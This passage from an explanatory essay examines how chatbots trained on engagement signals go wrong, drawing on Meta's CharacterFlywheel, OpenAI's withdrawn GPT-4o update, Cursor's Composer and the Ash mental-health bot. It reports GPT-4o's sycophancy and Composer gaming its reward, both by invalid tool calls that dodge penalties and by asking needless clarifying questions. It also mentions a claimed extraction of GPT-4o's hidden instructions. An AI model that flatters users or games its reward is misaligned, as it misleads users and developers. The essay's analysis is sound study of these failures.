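Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the test counted hearts per reply. Suppose conversations last ten replies and one in a hundred ends with a heart, which is a rate of 0.1% per reply. If the assistant ends conversations after eight replies, the rate rises to 0.125% with the same number of hearts. Han and colleagues report that the length of replies hardly changed, but give no figures for the length of conversations.

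The paper also does not report, even in its appendices, whether users in the three groups came back, and it leaves retention to future work. Because the researchers had already randomised users, they could have compared retention without a new experiment, using records of who returned.

The regression gave little reason to expect a detectable gain in retention. If the whole 8% were causal, an increase of 0.028 percentage points in hearts would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. If half of all users normally stay, detecting that increase would take more than a billion users in each group. An assistant that ends conversations too early could reduce retention by far more, and a test of ordinary size might have detected the loss.

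### CharacterFlywheel

Meta measured its stated goal, engagement, when it developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. A seven-day A/B test of each new version measured two aspects of engagement: *breadth*, how regularly people used the chatbots during the week, and *depth*, how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

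The proxy was the score of reward models, which they fitted mainly to annotators' choices between replies. Before each release they calculated a win rate, meaning how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. They did this separately for conversations with users and with internal testers:

| Version | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
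|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result for depth, which fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The change in breadth was indistinguishable from zero. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

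They then say win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%, though another passage puts the limit at 70%. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the stricter limit, but their results show version 14 at 68.1%. The two other versions that exceeded 65% on user traffic, 11 and 14, had the largest gains in breadth. Excluding version 12, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the gain in breadth is 0.85.

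The limit is therefore based on one failure and would have excluded the two best results for breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, although it too is based on one failure. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others.

The depth measure can also mislead, because a new version can change who uses the chatbots, so the two groups being compared may differ. If the new version attracts people who send only a few messages each, depth falls even though nobody sends fewer messages than before. This probably did not happen with version 12, since breadth hardly changed.

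Nie and colleagues also fitted models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue the conversation. They found four biases that make such models unsuitable as a direct reward:

- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the answer that follows, so the models favour long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good-nights, which rewards flattery.
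- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others, so a model can predict the reaction from the topic without judging the reply.
- The models give too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

The second bias produced Meta AI's goodbyes. The last two biases are confounding, because the topic and the user's mood can influence both the reply and the reaction. After version 12, Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples.

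Their logs also went out of date quickly. A reward model fitted to data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats with 61% accuracy on September's data but only 50% on November's, the same as guessing. New versions of the chatbot had led to conversations unlike those in the older log. In an A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

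Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being. The A/B tests measured none of these directly. People used the chatbots more, but the tests don't establish whether they were better off.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

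Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

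The A/B test's measurements may well all have been accurate. People can like replies that mislead them, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on signs that people liked its replies.

The tutoring service could make the same mistake with its chatbot. Suppose it randomly gives half of its students a new version that praises wrong answers, and those students rate the chatbot higher. They might do better on the exam because encouragement made them work harder, or worse because nobody corrected them. The ratings would be the same either way, so the service has to compare the two groups' exam results.

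In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users came to dislike flattery over time, but some may not. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its retirement in February 2026, and that some of them objected strongly to losing it. They were using a different version from the sycophantic one OpenAI had withdrawn, and they were a small group who had chosen to stay. Still, their attachment would count as a success on a measure of long-term satisfaction, although OpenAI had designed its newer model to discourage such relationships.

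How much the thumbs data contributed is unknown, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no test of each change alone. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions, which included a direction to "match the user's vibe". If the claim is correct, the instructions may have caused some of the sycophancy independently of training. Before restoring the old model, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the instructions.

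In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which drew on the Journal's reporting.

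Most of what outsiders know about these products comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's account gives no figures for its A/B test, and Meta removed the numbers from its graph of predicted and actual hearts. A company may never publish a failure that its users didn't notice. The companies' admissions are more credible than their claims of success, because they had reasons to leave the admissions out.

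### A coding agent and a mental-health chatbot

The software company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports an A/B test in which the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Code survival is a better measure of what a programmer wants than a heart reaction is of satisfaction, although bad code also survives if nobody checks it. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the fall in complaints.

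The agent also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written.

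Training on hearts made Meta AI ask fewer questions, because a reply that kept the conversation going was less likely to get a heart. Cursor's reward made Composer ask more questions, since asking one protected it from a penalty. Cursor was monitoring how often the agent edited code, so it noticed the change and corrected the reward.

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, is a harder case because its target is users' health. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained it on a composite of 26 predictions about what users would do next, such as whether they would report an insight, agree with the chatbot or return within a week (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users per group, the share of users who returned rose by 2.15 percentage points for the next day and 2.60 percentage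 points for within a week. Total time in conversation did not change significantly. Users also expressed more positive emotion and reported more insights, as judged by language models. Zhu and colleagues did not measure depression scores, because surveys burden users and many don't answer them.

They had chosen the composite using simulated users and a model fitted to past conversations to predict whether a user would return. One alternative weighted 17 behaviours by how strongly each was associated with returning. It raised predicted return by 1.41 points, compared with 1.47 for rewarding agreement alone and 1.54 for the composite. These differences are small, but rewarding agreement had sizeable side effects. It made the simulated users write shorter messages and express less distress, apparently because they were disclosing less. A company that tracked only expressed distress would have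 mistaken this for an improvement.

The predictions were also unreliable on unfamiliar conversations. One training method produced a chatbot that used "later" for 70% of its words. Its predicted gain in return was 7.0 points, close to the best method's 7.7. The predictor had learned from real conversations, which contained nothing like this, and Zhu and colleagues discovered the fault by reading the transcripts.

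Slingshot justifies using return as a proxy for health with observational evidence. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, call return "an adequate proxy", citing evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more on a depression questionnaire. They rewrote the chatbot's instructions over eight rounds of A/B tests and estimate that this raised next-day return by 13.2%. Combining the winners' measured gains would have given 29.4%, an overestimate because each round's winner tends to owe part of its measured gain to chance.

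Use and improvement could be linked because people who feel better keep using the chatbot, or because motivation produces both. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study, related use to depression and anxiety scores in 299 people and found that the relationship differed between those who were improving and the rest. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, measured Ash users' functioning over four weeks. But they compared people with their own earlier answers, and people who seek help at a low point often improve without it.

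Slingshot could test the link by adding a depression questionnaire to its next A/B test. If scores have a standard deviation of six points, about 580 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a one-point difference. The main risk is that the new version changes who answers, for instance by keeping unhappy users who would otherwise have left. Slingshot could reduce that risk by also sending the questionnaire to people who have stopped using the chatbot.
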